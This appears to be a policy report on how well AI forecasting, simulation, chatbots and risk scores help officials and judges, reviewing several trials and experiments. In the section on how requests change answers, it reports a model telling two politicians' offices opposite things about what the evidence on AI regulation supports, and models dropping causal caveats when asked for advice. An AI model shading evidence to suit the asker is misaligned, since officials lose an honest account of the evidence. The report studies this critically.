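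A more important objection for policy is that a system can score well on ForecastBench by staying close to market prices. For questions from prediction platforms, the benchmark gives entrants the current price, which already summarises what many people think. According to *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post (Dominus, 2026), no entrant had clearly beaten that price by August 2026, and 442 had done worse. A minister asking about a confidential draft policy would have no market price to give the system.

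These contests also compare AI alone with people alone, so they do not show how well officials would forecast with AI's help.

Asking several models is a limited safeguard, because their answers may not be independent. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) compared four leading models' forecasts for all 104 matches of the tournament. The models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none was more accurate than the betting market. Some agreement is expected, since independent experts would also agree about obvious favourites, but an official who gets the same answer from four models should not treat it as four independent opinions. Adding weaker systems doesn't help either. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

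### If we adopt this policy

Policymakers need to know what would happen if the government acted in a certain way, but most forecasting contests only test predictions of what will happen. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions of this kind about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and that they were preparing a better test.

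Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. In an invented example, researchers count how many of 100 past flood warnings ended in deaths.

| Type of flood | Deaths after evacuation | Deaths without evacuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 20 of 40 warnings | 9 of 10 warnings |
| Mild | 0 of 10 warnings | 4 of 40 warnings |
| All floods | 20 of 50 warnings (40%) | 13 of 50 warnings (26%) |

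Evacuation reduced the risk of deaths in both severe and mild floods. But governors usually ordered evacuations when the flood was severe, so deaths were more common after evacuations overall. A forecaster could therefore correctly put the chance of deaths at 40% if the governor orders an evacuation and 26% if the governor does not. A governor who took these forecasts as advice would choose not to evacuate, which would increase the risk.

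The solution in this example is to make separate forecasts for severe and mild floods. AI could do this for many factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but not for software. Alexander says at least one company is trying something like this, though there are no studies of how well it works. A person or model also has to identify the factors that matter. If nobody thinks of flood severity, separating the forecasts by the other nine factors won't help.

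FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to a commercial forecasting tool, rightly distinguishes between what happens if the world turns out a certain way and what happens if the user chooses a certain action. The tool has a separate function for each, but labelling the second kind of question as causal does not make the answer correct.

The institute is studying the difference with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and compare the outcomes. The results will show whether AI can tell the two kinds of question apart. But a model that understands the effects of a decision in *Freeciv* may still get a housing policy wrong, because the game's rules are much simpler and don't change.

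Forecasters of all kinds also struggle when the past is a poor guide. This limits how useful scenarios are to governments, which often want them because they face something new. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it then solved one.

### Plausible stories and missing causes

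A language model can write a convincing account of an epidemic without reasoning well about its causes. In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) had GPT-5 nano, a small model, play the mayor of a city of one million people. Each simulated week, it received the number of cases and decided how much to restrict businesses. In some runs, they also gave it a paragraph explaining how infections spread, how immunity slows them, and how restrictions affect both.

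The paragraph gave the model a good explanation of how the epidemic worked. In the simpler of two simulated cities, where people did not become more careful as cases rose, it reduced cases over a year by about a third. Without the paragraph, averaging the decisions of ten AI mayors increased cases by about a third compared with a single mayor. With it, averaging cut cases by about half.

Real officials would find this harder to copy. The researchers could describe the simulated city correctly in a paragraph because they had built it, whereas experts on a real epidemic may disagree about how people will respond to restrictions. The study's measures of success also left out the economic cost of closing businesses, although the mayor's instructions mentioned it. Many disagreements about epidemic policy are about whether the benefits of closures justify that cost.

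Models can also omit caveats about causation that they are able to produce. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested four models from 2026 on six cases in which the evidence showed a correlation but not a cause. For example, companies that adopted AI had labour costs 15% lower on average, but they may also have differed from the others in size or industry. Such caveats appeared in 91.7% to 100% of the models' answers when Okumura asked for an academic examination of the data, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when Okumura asked for management advice based on the same data.

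Almost all the cautious advice came from one case, in which the prompt asked how the company should judge the evidence. The other five prompts asked for things like a proposal or an explanation to present at a meeting, and only one of 200 answers to them was properly cautious. Okumura then asked the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships". This raised the share of cautious answers to 73.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and at least 93% for the other three models.

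The comparison exaggerates the effect of the academic setting, because only the academic prompt explicitly told the models to consider causal relationships. One of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.7, also scored all the answers, though Okumura checked 50 of them and agreed with 90% of the scores. The cases were about businesses, but officials ask for the same kind of help when they brief a minister, so the problem probably carries over. Okumura's follow-up question takes little enough effort to ask every time, and officials could go further by asking how to judge the evidence before they ask for a recommendation.

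### How the request changes the answer

A model's assessment of evidence can also depend on who is asking or who the answer is for. Marsh reports small tests by AlgorithmWatch using prompts like those officials might write. In one, a policy analyst needed replies to emails from the offices of two German politicians, Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD and Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both offices asked what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supported. The reply to Esken's office favoured strong regulation, while the reply to Merz's favoured caution about sweeping rules. The model expressed medium confidence in both.

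Marsh attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But each email also described the office's concerns about regulation, so the test does not show whether the names or the stated opinions caused it. Either explanation is concerning, because both emails asked for an evidence-based answer. If two ministries used the same model to prepare for a joint meeting, each could arrive believing that the evidence supported its position.

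In another test, a model rated an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. The score was 0.78 when the prompt attributed the argument to an economic institute at a Swiss university, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. According to the model's response, this position was implausible for the foundation. Suspecting a false attribution may be sensible, but it has little to do with the argument's strength. Many people would find an argument for nuclear power more convincing if it came from a longstanding opponent.

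Marsh says that similar changes sometimes had no effect, and that the tests do not show how common the problem is. The tests are still relevant to simulations, which rely on telling models who the actors are and what they want. Marsh supports the advice to try several prompts for the same question. An official could also leave out the names and the minister's known views when asking about evidence, and add them back only when drafting the briefing.

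### Simulating an international crisis

International crises are probably the hardest cases. A president deciding whether to blockade a port might use a tool to simulate the rival government's response. But the rival's discussions are secret, and its leaders have good reasons to mislead outsiders about what they would do, so the simulation is a guess based on public statements and past behaviour. Officials also have no routine version of such a crisis on which to check the simulation before relying on it in an emergency.

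Suppose the rival backs down in 90 of 100 simulated runs of the blockade. All 100 runs may depend on the same guess that the rival's leaders fear a war more than looking weak at home. If that guess is wrong, every run shares the error, and the president may not find out until ships are in position. An adviser could easily overlook this and read the result as strong evidence that the blockade will work.

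The ten runs in which the rival did not back down may be more useful. The president's staff can ask how those runs differed from the others and whether intelligence agencies could detect the difference early. For example, if the rival usually moved its submarines out of port before escalating, the staff would know what to watch for. Naval experts would still need to judge whether that sign is realistic or just a detail that makes a good story.

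## Whether judges decide better when AI assists them

Judges, like governors, seldom find out what would have happened if they had decided differently. But courts decide thousands of similar cases a year, so researchers can provide an AI tool to only some judges, or for only some cases, and compare the results. They have done this with a chatbot in Pakistan and a risk score in Wisconsin, and in both trials the judges still made the final decisions. Neither trial tested scenario analysis, so the results are only indirect evidence about it.

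### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial courts

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with eight in Brazil, and its district courts had about 1.86 million pending cases in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report a trial of JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built with the country's judiciary for these courts. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family. For each question, software searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and passes the ten best-matching passages to the model, which cites them in footnotes the judge can open.

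The 1,559 judges in the trial, all volunteers, came from 118 district courts and made up about half of the country's trial judges. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, and made one much larger because the judicial academy wanted more judges to have the tool and the training.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
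| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures with assignments. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting with the tool, and learned to check its answers against the sources.

The targeted course greatly increased judges' use of the tool. Forty weeks after getting access, judges who took it had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, while those who had the tool but took the general course had sent fewer than 50. Enthusiasm doesn't seem to explain the gap, since support for using AI in judicial work was about 0.2 points higher on a four-point scale in both groups with access than in the control group.

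In a survey about three months after the course, 55% of judges in the control group said they used generative AI at work at least once or twice a week. The survey comparisons therefore show the effect of adding JudgeGPT, not of introducing AI to judges who had none.

### From individual judges to district records

The most important result is that courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. Pakistan's published court records give only a total for each district and year, so Mehmood and colleagues had to convert the assignment of individual judges into a measure for whole districts:

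1. They matched each judge to a district, using the name of the court that the judge gave in a survey.
2. They counted the judges in each district who received JudgeGPT and the targeted training in March 2024, and divided by the number of judges working there in 2023.
3. They tested whether the number of resolved cases rose more in 2024 in districts where this share was larger, after allowing for lasting differences between districts and for nationwide changes from year to year.

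Going from no trained judges to a fully trained court would add an estimated 9,239 resolved cases a year. In the median district, 20% of judges had the training, which gives 0.2 × 9,239 = 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,201 cases.

This estimate is less certain than the size of the trial suggests. Random assignment determined which volunteers got the tool first, but not how many judges volunteered in each district. Districts with many keen judges would tend to have a larger share of their judges trained, and they might have sped up in 2024 anyway. Mehmood and colleagues found no significant differences beforehand between districts with larger and smaller shares of trained judges. That is reassuring, but not as good as randomly assigning whole districts. The year was also unusual, because the number of cases closed nationwide jumped from 3.3 million to nearly 5 million.

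The effect per judge is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges raised a district's output by 6.3% while their colleagues worked as before, each trained judge must have resolved nearly a third more cases over the year. Yet between April and August 2024, when only this first group had access to JudgeGPT, registered users averaged about eight conversations a month with it. Judges in the trial typically reported deciding more than 100 cases a month. Judges may have reused text from some conversations in many cases, but a gain of a third still seems high.

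A summary table also lists trained shares as high as 48, although a share cannot exceed one. If the calculation used those values, a few districts could have had a very large influence on the result. The estimate still stayed positive when Mehmood and colleagues left out one region at a time.

The case records cannot be used to separate the effect of the tool from that of the training, because they stop at the end of 2024 and the judges who got the tool with only the general course did not start until February 2025. The fourfold difference in use is good evidence that training affects adoption, but nobody has shown that training affects the number of cases resolved. Mehmood and colleagues also added the court records to their analysis after registering the trial, because the data became available later. A real gain in speed is plausible, but the 6.3% estimate could easily be too high.

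### What appeals and writing scores can show

A court can resolve cases faster by deciding them carelessly, so Mehmood and colleagues also examined appeals. The average was 19.4 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. In a district with the median share of trained judges, the estimated rate was about 0.17 lower, a drop of less than 1%. This result did not hold under the strictest statistical checks.

A large rise in appeals would have been a warning sign, so its absence is useful evidence. But appeals are a poor measure of whether rulings are correct. People appeal when they are unhappy with a ruling, can afford to challenge it and think they might win. A tenant who wrongly loses may have no money for an appeal, and a landlord may appeal a correct ruling to delay paying. The records also include only appeals to another judge within the district courts, so Mehmood and colleagues cannot yet see appeals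 to the High Courts or how often higher courts reverse the rulings.

Timing alone could explain the small fall. At the average rate, 1,848 extra cases would lead to about 36 extra appeals. A case is counted as soon as it is resolved, but the appeal may come months later. If only five or six of those appeals arrived after the end of the year, the rate for 2024 would fall by about 0.17 even if the rulings were no better.

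The trial also measured the quality of written judgments. GPT-5-mini, a small language model, compared judgments that the same judge had written before and after the course on clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later judgments better about 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, compared with 42% for the control group. The difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

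Two Pakistani lawyers checked the measure of writing quality by comparing 90 pairs of judgments without knowing which came first. Excluding ties, they agreed with each other on 73% of the pairs and with the model on 71%. So the model judged writing roughly as well as a second lawyer, though the lawyers' agreement with each other was modest.

The judges had chosen which judgments to submit, and those with JudgeGPT submitted text that a detection tool was more likely to classify as AI-generated. A language model may favour that style. More seriously, neither the model nor the lawyers had the trial record. A judge who believed the wrong witness about a broken lift could write a clear, well-organised judgment for the wrong side, and it would score well. The writing score can show whether judgments became easier to follow and better argued, but not whether the right party won.

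### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to classify the judges' conversations. The table shows the most common judicial tasks, plus criticism, which was rare. Some conversations included more than one task.

| Task | Average share of a judge's conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Answering general questions about the law | 39.7% |
| Improving text the judge had written | 16.7% |
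| Writing new text | 15.2% |
| Finding statutes or precedents | 11.8% |
| Suggesting how to decide a case | 7.8% |
| Summarising or answering questions about a document | 4.2% |
| Criticising an argument or draft | 1.5% |

The targeted course shifted participants' use of AI towards improving text and summarising, and away from general legal questions, which the lecturers had warned were especially likely to produce invented answers. This is encouraging because a judge can check a corrected paragraph against the original in a minute, while checking an explanation of the law takes research.

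Still, the average judge asked JudgeGPT to do substantive work in about 18% of conversations, such as choosing the outcome or writing the reasons from little more than the facts. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a family business and asked "what should be the fate of case?" Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That is probably true of most conversations, but 18% is a lot for a court system that expects judges to decide cases themselves. The logs do not show whether the judges adopted the answers.

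The trial is good evidence about research and drafting assistants in overloaded courts, but much weaker evidence about scenario analysis. Judges hardly ever asked for criticism of a draft, the task closest to the checkpoints that Dominguez Braswell proposes. None of the categories covers changing the facts of a case to test a rule.

### A risk score in Dane County

The Wisconsin trial came closer to measuring whether decisions were correct, but it tested a much older kind of tool, the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses a defendant's age and criminal history to produce separate risk scores for missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A simple formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The tool is not a language model and gives no reasons tailored to the case.

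Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County. At a defendant's first hearing, the judge either set cash bail, which requires a deposit, or accepted a signature bond, which does not. In a randomly selected half of the cases, the judge saw an algorithm's score and recommendation. The researchers could calculate the recommendation in every case, so they could also measure how often the judge's decision matched it when the judge had not seen it.

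| Judge's decision and score's recommendation | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge chose signature bond, score recommended cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, score recommended signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Total cases | 943 | 948 |
| Cases in agreement | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

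The last column shows that the judge agreed with the score in about three-quarters of cases after seeing it. The judge agreed with it in 69.9% of cases without seeing it, so seeing the score raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, or about 53 of the 948 cases.

The score hardly changed how often the judge set cash bail (25.2% of cases without the score and 25.6% with it), but it apparently changed which defendants had to pay. When the score recommended cash bail, the judge set it 52% of the time after seeing the recommendation and 43% of the time without seeing it. When the score recommended a signature bond, the judge was also slightly more likely to choose one after seeing the recommendation.

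Ben-Michael and colleagues found that AI assistance did not significantly change the judge's misclassification rate, the share of decisions that were wrong given how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. This held for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes.

When a judge has only two options, changing a decision either corrects a mistake or introduces one. If the score changed some decisions but left the error rate about the same, it must have introduced about as many mistakes as it corrected. Greater agreement with a tool is therefore not evidence that judges are deciding better.

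### Measuring mistakes nobody can see

The misclassification rate is hard to calculate because a judge can make two kinds of mistake, and only one is visible. If a defendant gets a signature bond and then commits a crime, the crime appears in the records. If a defendant gets cash bail but would have behaved well without it, nobody can tell, because that person was never released on a signature bond. Some defendants pay the bail and go free, but having money at stake may change how they behave.

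Random assignment gets round this. An invented example shows how, with 1,000 defendants in each group.

| Result | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond, defendant behaved | 600 | 610 |
| Signature bond, defendant offended | 100 | 90 |
| Cash bail, behaviour without it unknown | 300 | 300 |

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 defendants in each group would behave on a signature bond. The judge without the score gave such a bond to 600 of them, so the other 200 got cash bail unnecessarily. With the score, 190 did. If the true total is 850, the numbers are 250 and 240. We don't know the total, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so the difference is ten whatever the total is. With the score, there were also ten fewer offences among defendants on signature bonds, which makes 20 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases.

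The method can therefore measure how much the score changed the error rate without measuring the error rate itself. In the real trial, the estimated change was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

The comparison assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That would fail if, for example, the judge told a defendant about a high score and frightened them into behaving. The comparison also assumes that seeing the score in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in others. A judge who sees hundreds of scores may learn to apply the formula's logic in cases without one, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should.

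The method might suit scenario tools that predict events, such as whether a tenant will pay under a repayment plan. It would not work for questions such as whether a scooter is a "vehicle", because no later event can settle them.

### The score or a language model alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if bail decisions had been based on the score alone. This is harder because no defendant's bail was decided that way. When the score recommended a signature bond but the judge set cash bail, the result of following the score is unknown, so the researchers could calculate only a range.

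Even so, the score would clearly have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. It recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, while the judge set it in about a quarter. Only about 5% of defendants had a new violent crime on record, so by that measure most of the score's cash bail recommendations were bound to be unnecessary.

Whether the judge or the score is better overall depends on how bad each mistake is. For new violent crime, the judge was clearly better if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as one offence by a defendant on a signature bond. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below those thresholds the data did not show which was better, and the score was not clearly better at any value the researchers tried. Someone who cares far more about preventing violence than about unnecessary bail could reasonably find this result inconclusive.

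The researchers then gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose. It was also harsher than the judge and made more mistakes overall. This is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. The prompt also asked Llama 3 for its answer before its explanation, which gave it little chance to reason first. But a stronger model would still lack information if it saw only a dozen facts from a form, while the judge could hear from the lawyers and see the defendant.

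### When judges overrule the score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk assessment tools in criminal courts, most of it from the United States. They conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Most of the tools are old statistical scores, so the review offers little evidence about what a modern language model could do.

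Judges often overrule the scores, and they have some reason to. In one set of studies that the review cites, pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of prediction. This means that if we picked one defendant who went on to miss court or offend and one who did not, the tool would rate the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A judge who has useful information that the tool lacks should sometimes disagree with it.

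Whether overriding the algorithm helps depends on the judge. In Dane County, the judge departed from the recommendation in 24% of cases after seeing it, with no clear sign that this improved the decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though an address is weak evidence of whether someone will misbehave.

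An average across judges can hide the difference between those whose overrides improve decisions and those whose overrides make them worse. A court would do better to find out which judges' overrides help than to set one rule for everyone. Requiring every judge to follow the score would prevent good overrides as well as bad ones, and leaving every judge free would allow both. However, identifying the judges whose overrides help requires many cases per judge and outcomes that the court can observe.

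Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research by Yi-Jen Ho on more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. Recommending alternatives to jail, such as probation, for offenders with low risk scores made them more likely to avoid jail, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny.

About 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation for an alternative to jail, compared with 25.71% when the judge chose jail instead. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces reoffending. But judges may have jailed the people who seemed most dangerous based on factors the score did not include. If so, those offenders would have reoffended more often whatever the sentence. The forecasts in the flood example were misleading for the same reason.

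Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac also studied risk assessment in Virginia sentencing and reached a less favourable result. They estimated, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, that always following the score would have shortened sentences and put fewer people in jail, but slightly increased reoffending. The estimate assumes that jailed offenders would have behaved like released offenders with the same score. If judges were jailing the more dangerous offenders among those with the same score, the increase would have been larger. So the score probably helped to reduce jail time, as Virginia's legislature wanted, but the claim that it also reduced reoffending is doubtful.

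The influence of Virginia's recommendations also declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this decline and the frequent overrides as evidence against widespread over-reliance. That seems fair for risk scores on average, but the evidence does not show how judges respond when a particular recommendation is wrong. Laboratory studies can test this by planting errors. A bare score is also much easier to dismiss than a page of fluent legal reasoning, so judges may be less resistant to language models than to scores.

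### Speed, consistency and correctness

The case for AI is strongest on speed. The gain in Pakistan may have been much smaller than 6.3%, but JudgeGPT was cheap to run, at about $2.73 a month per registered user, excluding staff and development. Mehmood and colleagues estimate savings of $38.50 for every dollar spent, though that figure depends on the uncertain increase in resolved cases. It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Only 234 of the 1,531 registered users logged in during May 2026, though some may have moved to newer chatbots, which would make the fall in use less worrying.

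The best evidence on consistency favours algorithms working alone. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' bail decisions with predictions from a machine-learning model. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did, because a model that learns what judges usually do can leave out the effects of a tiring afternoon or a defendant's manner.

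That advantage may disappear when judges can overrule the model. In Virginia, the recommendations narrowed the gap between sentences for men and women. But although offenders with the same record received the same score, judges declined to follow recommendations for leniency more often when the offender was Black, and Black offenders received jail terms about a month longer than similar white offenders. The Pakistan trial found no clear change in biased language about women or religion, but it did not test whether judges with JudgeGPT would decide the same case alike.

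Nobody has shown that AI makes judges' decisions more correct. In the Dane County trial, the only one here that could measure mistakes directly, the score did not reduce them. In Pakistan, reversals by higher courts would be better evidence than appeal rates, but Mehmood and colleagues expect that it will take several years to have enough of them. Reversals would also cover only appealed cases.

These measures could also miss the benefits of scenario analysis. Suppose a judge spends an extra hour on hypotheticals, notices that a rule is too broad and writes a narrower one. The court would resolve fewer cases that week, the losing party might appeal anyway, and the benefit would go mostly to people in later disputes that no study was tracking.

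## Whether people accept wrong AI advice

A high rate of agreement does not show that judges rely too much on a tool, because most of its advice may be right. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the risk score in about three-quarters of cases after seeing it, but would have agreed in most of those cases without it. Researchers can test over-reliance more directly by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. In such experiments, people have accepted wrong advice anywhere from one time in six to four times in five.

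### Why wrong advice gets through

As an AI tool improves, a judge has to spend more time checking for each mistake found. Suppose a full check of a draft takes an hour and always finds any mistake. If one draft in 20 contains a mistake, the judge spends 20 hours on average to find one. If one in 200 does, the judge spends 200 hours. A judge with a long list of cases will eventually skip a check, and usually nothing will go wrong, which makes the next check easier to skip.

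Legal drafts are especially slow to check. If a draft judgment lets a tenant withhold rent over a broken lift, the judge can confirm in a minute that a cited precedent exists, but has to read it to confirm that it supports the draft's argument. The judge also has to repeat the legal research to find out whether the draft omits a better precedent for the landlord, and go back through the record to find out whether it omits a neighbour's testimony. Finding omissions can therefore take as much time as the draft saved.

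Good writing also makes a draft look better researched than it is. When a lawyer writes a clear argument with apt citations, a reader can reasonably infer that somebody did the research, because such an argument is hard to write otherwise. A language model can write just as well without having found the right law. In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) argues that this persuasive, human-like prose encourages legal professionals to rely on the output, while any invented material hides how the system reached its conclusion.

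Officials may also feel that following a tool spreads the blame, because if it turns out to be wrong they can say that colleagues would have done the same. If they overrule it and are wrong, they have to explain why. Some procedures also make it harder to disagree with the tool. Prison officials in Catalonia, for example, use a system called RisCanvi to rate how likely inmates are to reoffend. They can confirm a rating with one click but need a second person's approval to change it, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024).

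Officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Agudo and colleagues treat this as a sign of excessive compliance. They may be right, but the 3.2% covers all ratings, not just the high-risk ones. If most inmates get a lower rating and most of those inmates don't reoffend, officials could agree with nearly every rating and rarely be wrong.

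In a ministry, responsibility can also get lost as advice moves upwards. Marsh warns that officials may pass chatbot answers to their seniors, and then to ministers, without anyone considering the trade-offs. Officials who prompt a chatbot in similar ways may also get similar answers and mistake them for a consensus.

### How over-reliance can coexist with better decisions

People can accept far too much wrong advice and still decide better with a tool than without it. Suppose a judge working alone decides 800 of 1,000 cases correctly, and with a tool accepts right advice 95% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. Each case has only two possible answers, so the judge decides correctly by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice.

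If the tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, the judge accepts its advice in 0.95 × 900 = 855 of them. The judge rejects its advice in 0.2 × 100 = 20 of the cases where the tool is wrong. That makes 875 correct decisions, 75 more than the judge would reach alone. The table shows the same calculation for two weaker tools.

| Cases the tool gets right | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Judge's correct decisions |
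| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | 855 | 20 | 875 |
| 800 | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| 600 | 570 | 80 | 650 |

The judge accepts four out of five wrong answers in every row, but the best tool adds 75 correct decisions and the worst removes 150. A tool exactly as accurate as the judge leaves the number of correct decisions unchanged.

The same thing can happen when a single tool is better at some cases than others. Suppose the tool that gets 900 cases right handles 800 routine cases very well and 200 unusual ones poorly, while the judge working without it is right 80% of the time in both groups.

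| Correct decisions | 800 routine cases | 200 unusual cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool alone | 780 | 120 |
| Judge alone | 640 | 160 |
| Judge with the tool | 745 | 130 |

The judge still makes 75 more correct decisions overall, with 105 more in routine cases and 30 fewer in unusual ones. A litigant with an unusual case now has a 65% chance of a correct decision instead of 80%. A court that looked only at the total would conclude that the tool was working well.

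A real judge might be more sceptical in unusual cases, which would reduce the loss. But the judge would first have to notice that the case is unusual, which is less likely when a confidently worded draft describes it as routine.

### Judging defendants with a faulty tool

Agudo and colleagues gave 150 people in Spain, nearly all without a legal background, a task that resembles a judge's. Participants assessed whether defendants were guilty of homicide, making threats or trespassing. For each case, they read seven witness statements that either all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence. They also saw an assessment, supposedly from an AI system, that the probability of guilt was high or low. The assessment matched the statements in the first two cases, but in the third it was deliberately wrong and contradicted them.

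Half of the participants saw the AI's assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own view. The other half gave their own view first, then saw the assessment and confirmed or changed it. Everyone could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low.

In the third case, 66% of people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong assessment gave the right answer, compared with 37% of those who had. When the first group then saw the assessment, its share of right answers fell to 43%, so forming a view beforehand gave people little lasting protection.

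Few participants simply copied the mistake. The table shows what participants chose in the third case when they saw the wrong assessment.

| Choice with the wrong assessment on screen | Own view first (74 people) | AI first (76 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 32 | 26 |
| Medium probability of guilt | 32 | 35 |
| Same wrong answer as the AI | 10 | 15 |

Most of the damage came from people becoming unsure rather than adopting the machine's answer. Some had read seven statements pointing to innocence, for example, and became unsure after a machine gave the opposite opinion without explanation. Counting only copied answers would have put the rate of over-reliance at 17% and missed this effect. It could matter a good deal in a criminal court when the defendant is guilty, because a judge who becomes unsure should acquit. If the defendant is innocent, an unsure judge may still reach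 the right verdict.

In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine cases, three of them with wrong advice, and gave their own ratings of the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence, the average rating was 18 among people who had not seen the wrong advice and 28 among those who had. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 without the wrong advice and 71 with it. About a fifth to a quarter of participants copied at least one of the three wrong assessments. Correct advice made no significant difference in this experiment, perhaps because the cases were easy enough to judge without it.

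The easy cases make these results more worrying in one respect, because people wavered on questions they could answer by themselves. But the AI gave only a rating, while a language model would also give reasons and might explain away the seven statements.

### Following a chatbot on logic puzzles

People are much more likely to accept wrong advice when the wrong answer is tempting. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven logic puzzles that each had an obvious but incorrect answer. In one famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

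Some participants could consult a chatbot that ran GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. The table shows the results of the first experiment, conducted with 359 people in a laboratory.

| Condition | Puzzles solved correctly |
| --- | --- |
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
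| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants opened the chatbot for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time, almost the same rates as the judge in the invented example. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77% compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

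The 80% figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled. People without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who accepted its tempting answer would probably have chosen it anyway. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the harm better, though it understates the effect on people who consulted the chatbot because it includes those who didn't.

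In another experiment, with 450 people online, Shaw and Nave tested whether incentives and feedback would help. Half of the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong rather than just more suspicious.

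People given incentives and feedback still accepted the chatbot's wrong advice more than half of the time. Incentives and feedback also improved people's answers when they had no chatbot, which makes the protection against wrong advice look weaker.

| Puzzles solved correctly | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| With the chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

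The gap between the rows is about 12 percentage points without incentives and feedback, and 19 with them. The comparison is rough because each participant solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. Still, the incentives and feedback seem to have made people better at the puzzles but not reduced the harm from the chatbot's wrong advice.

Courts would find this combination of incentives and feedback hard to copy. A judge who misreads a lease may hear about it a year later from an appeal court, or never. Shaw and Nave did not test incentives without feedback, so their results do not show whether a judge's desire to get cases right would be enough on its own.

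Time pressure made little difference in Shaw and Nave's study. People given only 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice 72% of the time, compared with 75% for people with no limit. Lack of time therefore cannot fully explain why people follow wrong advice, and giving judges longer to read AI drafts may not make them check more carefully.

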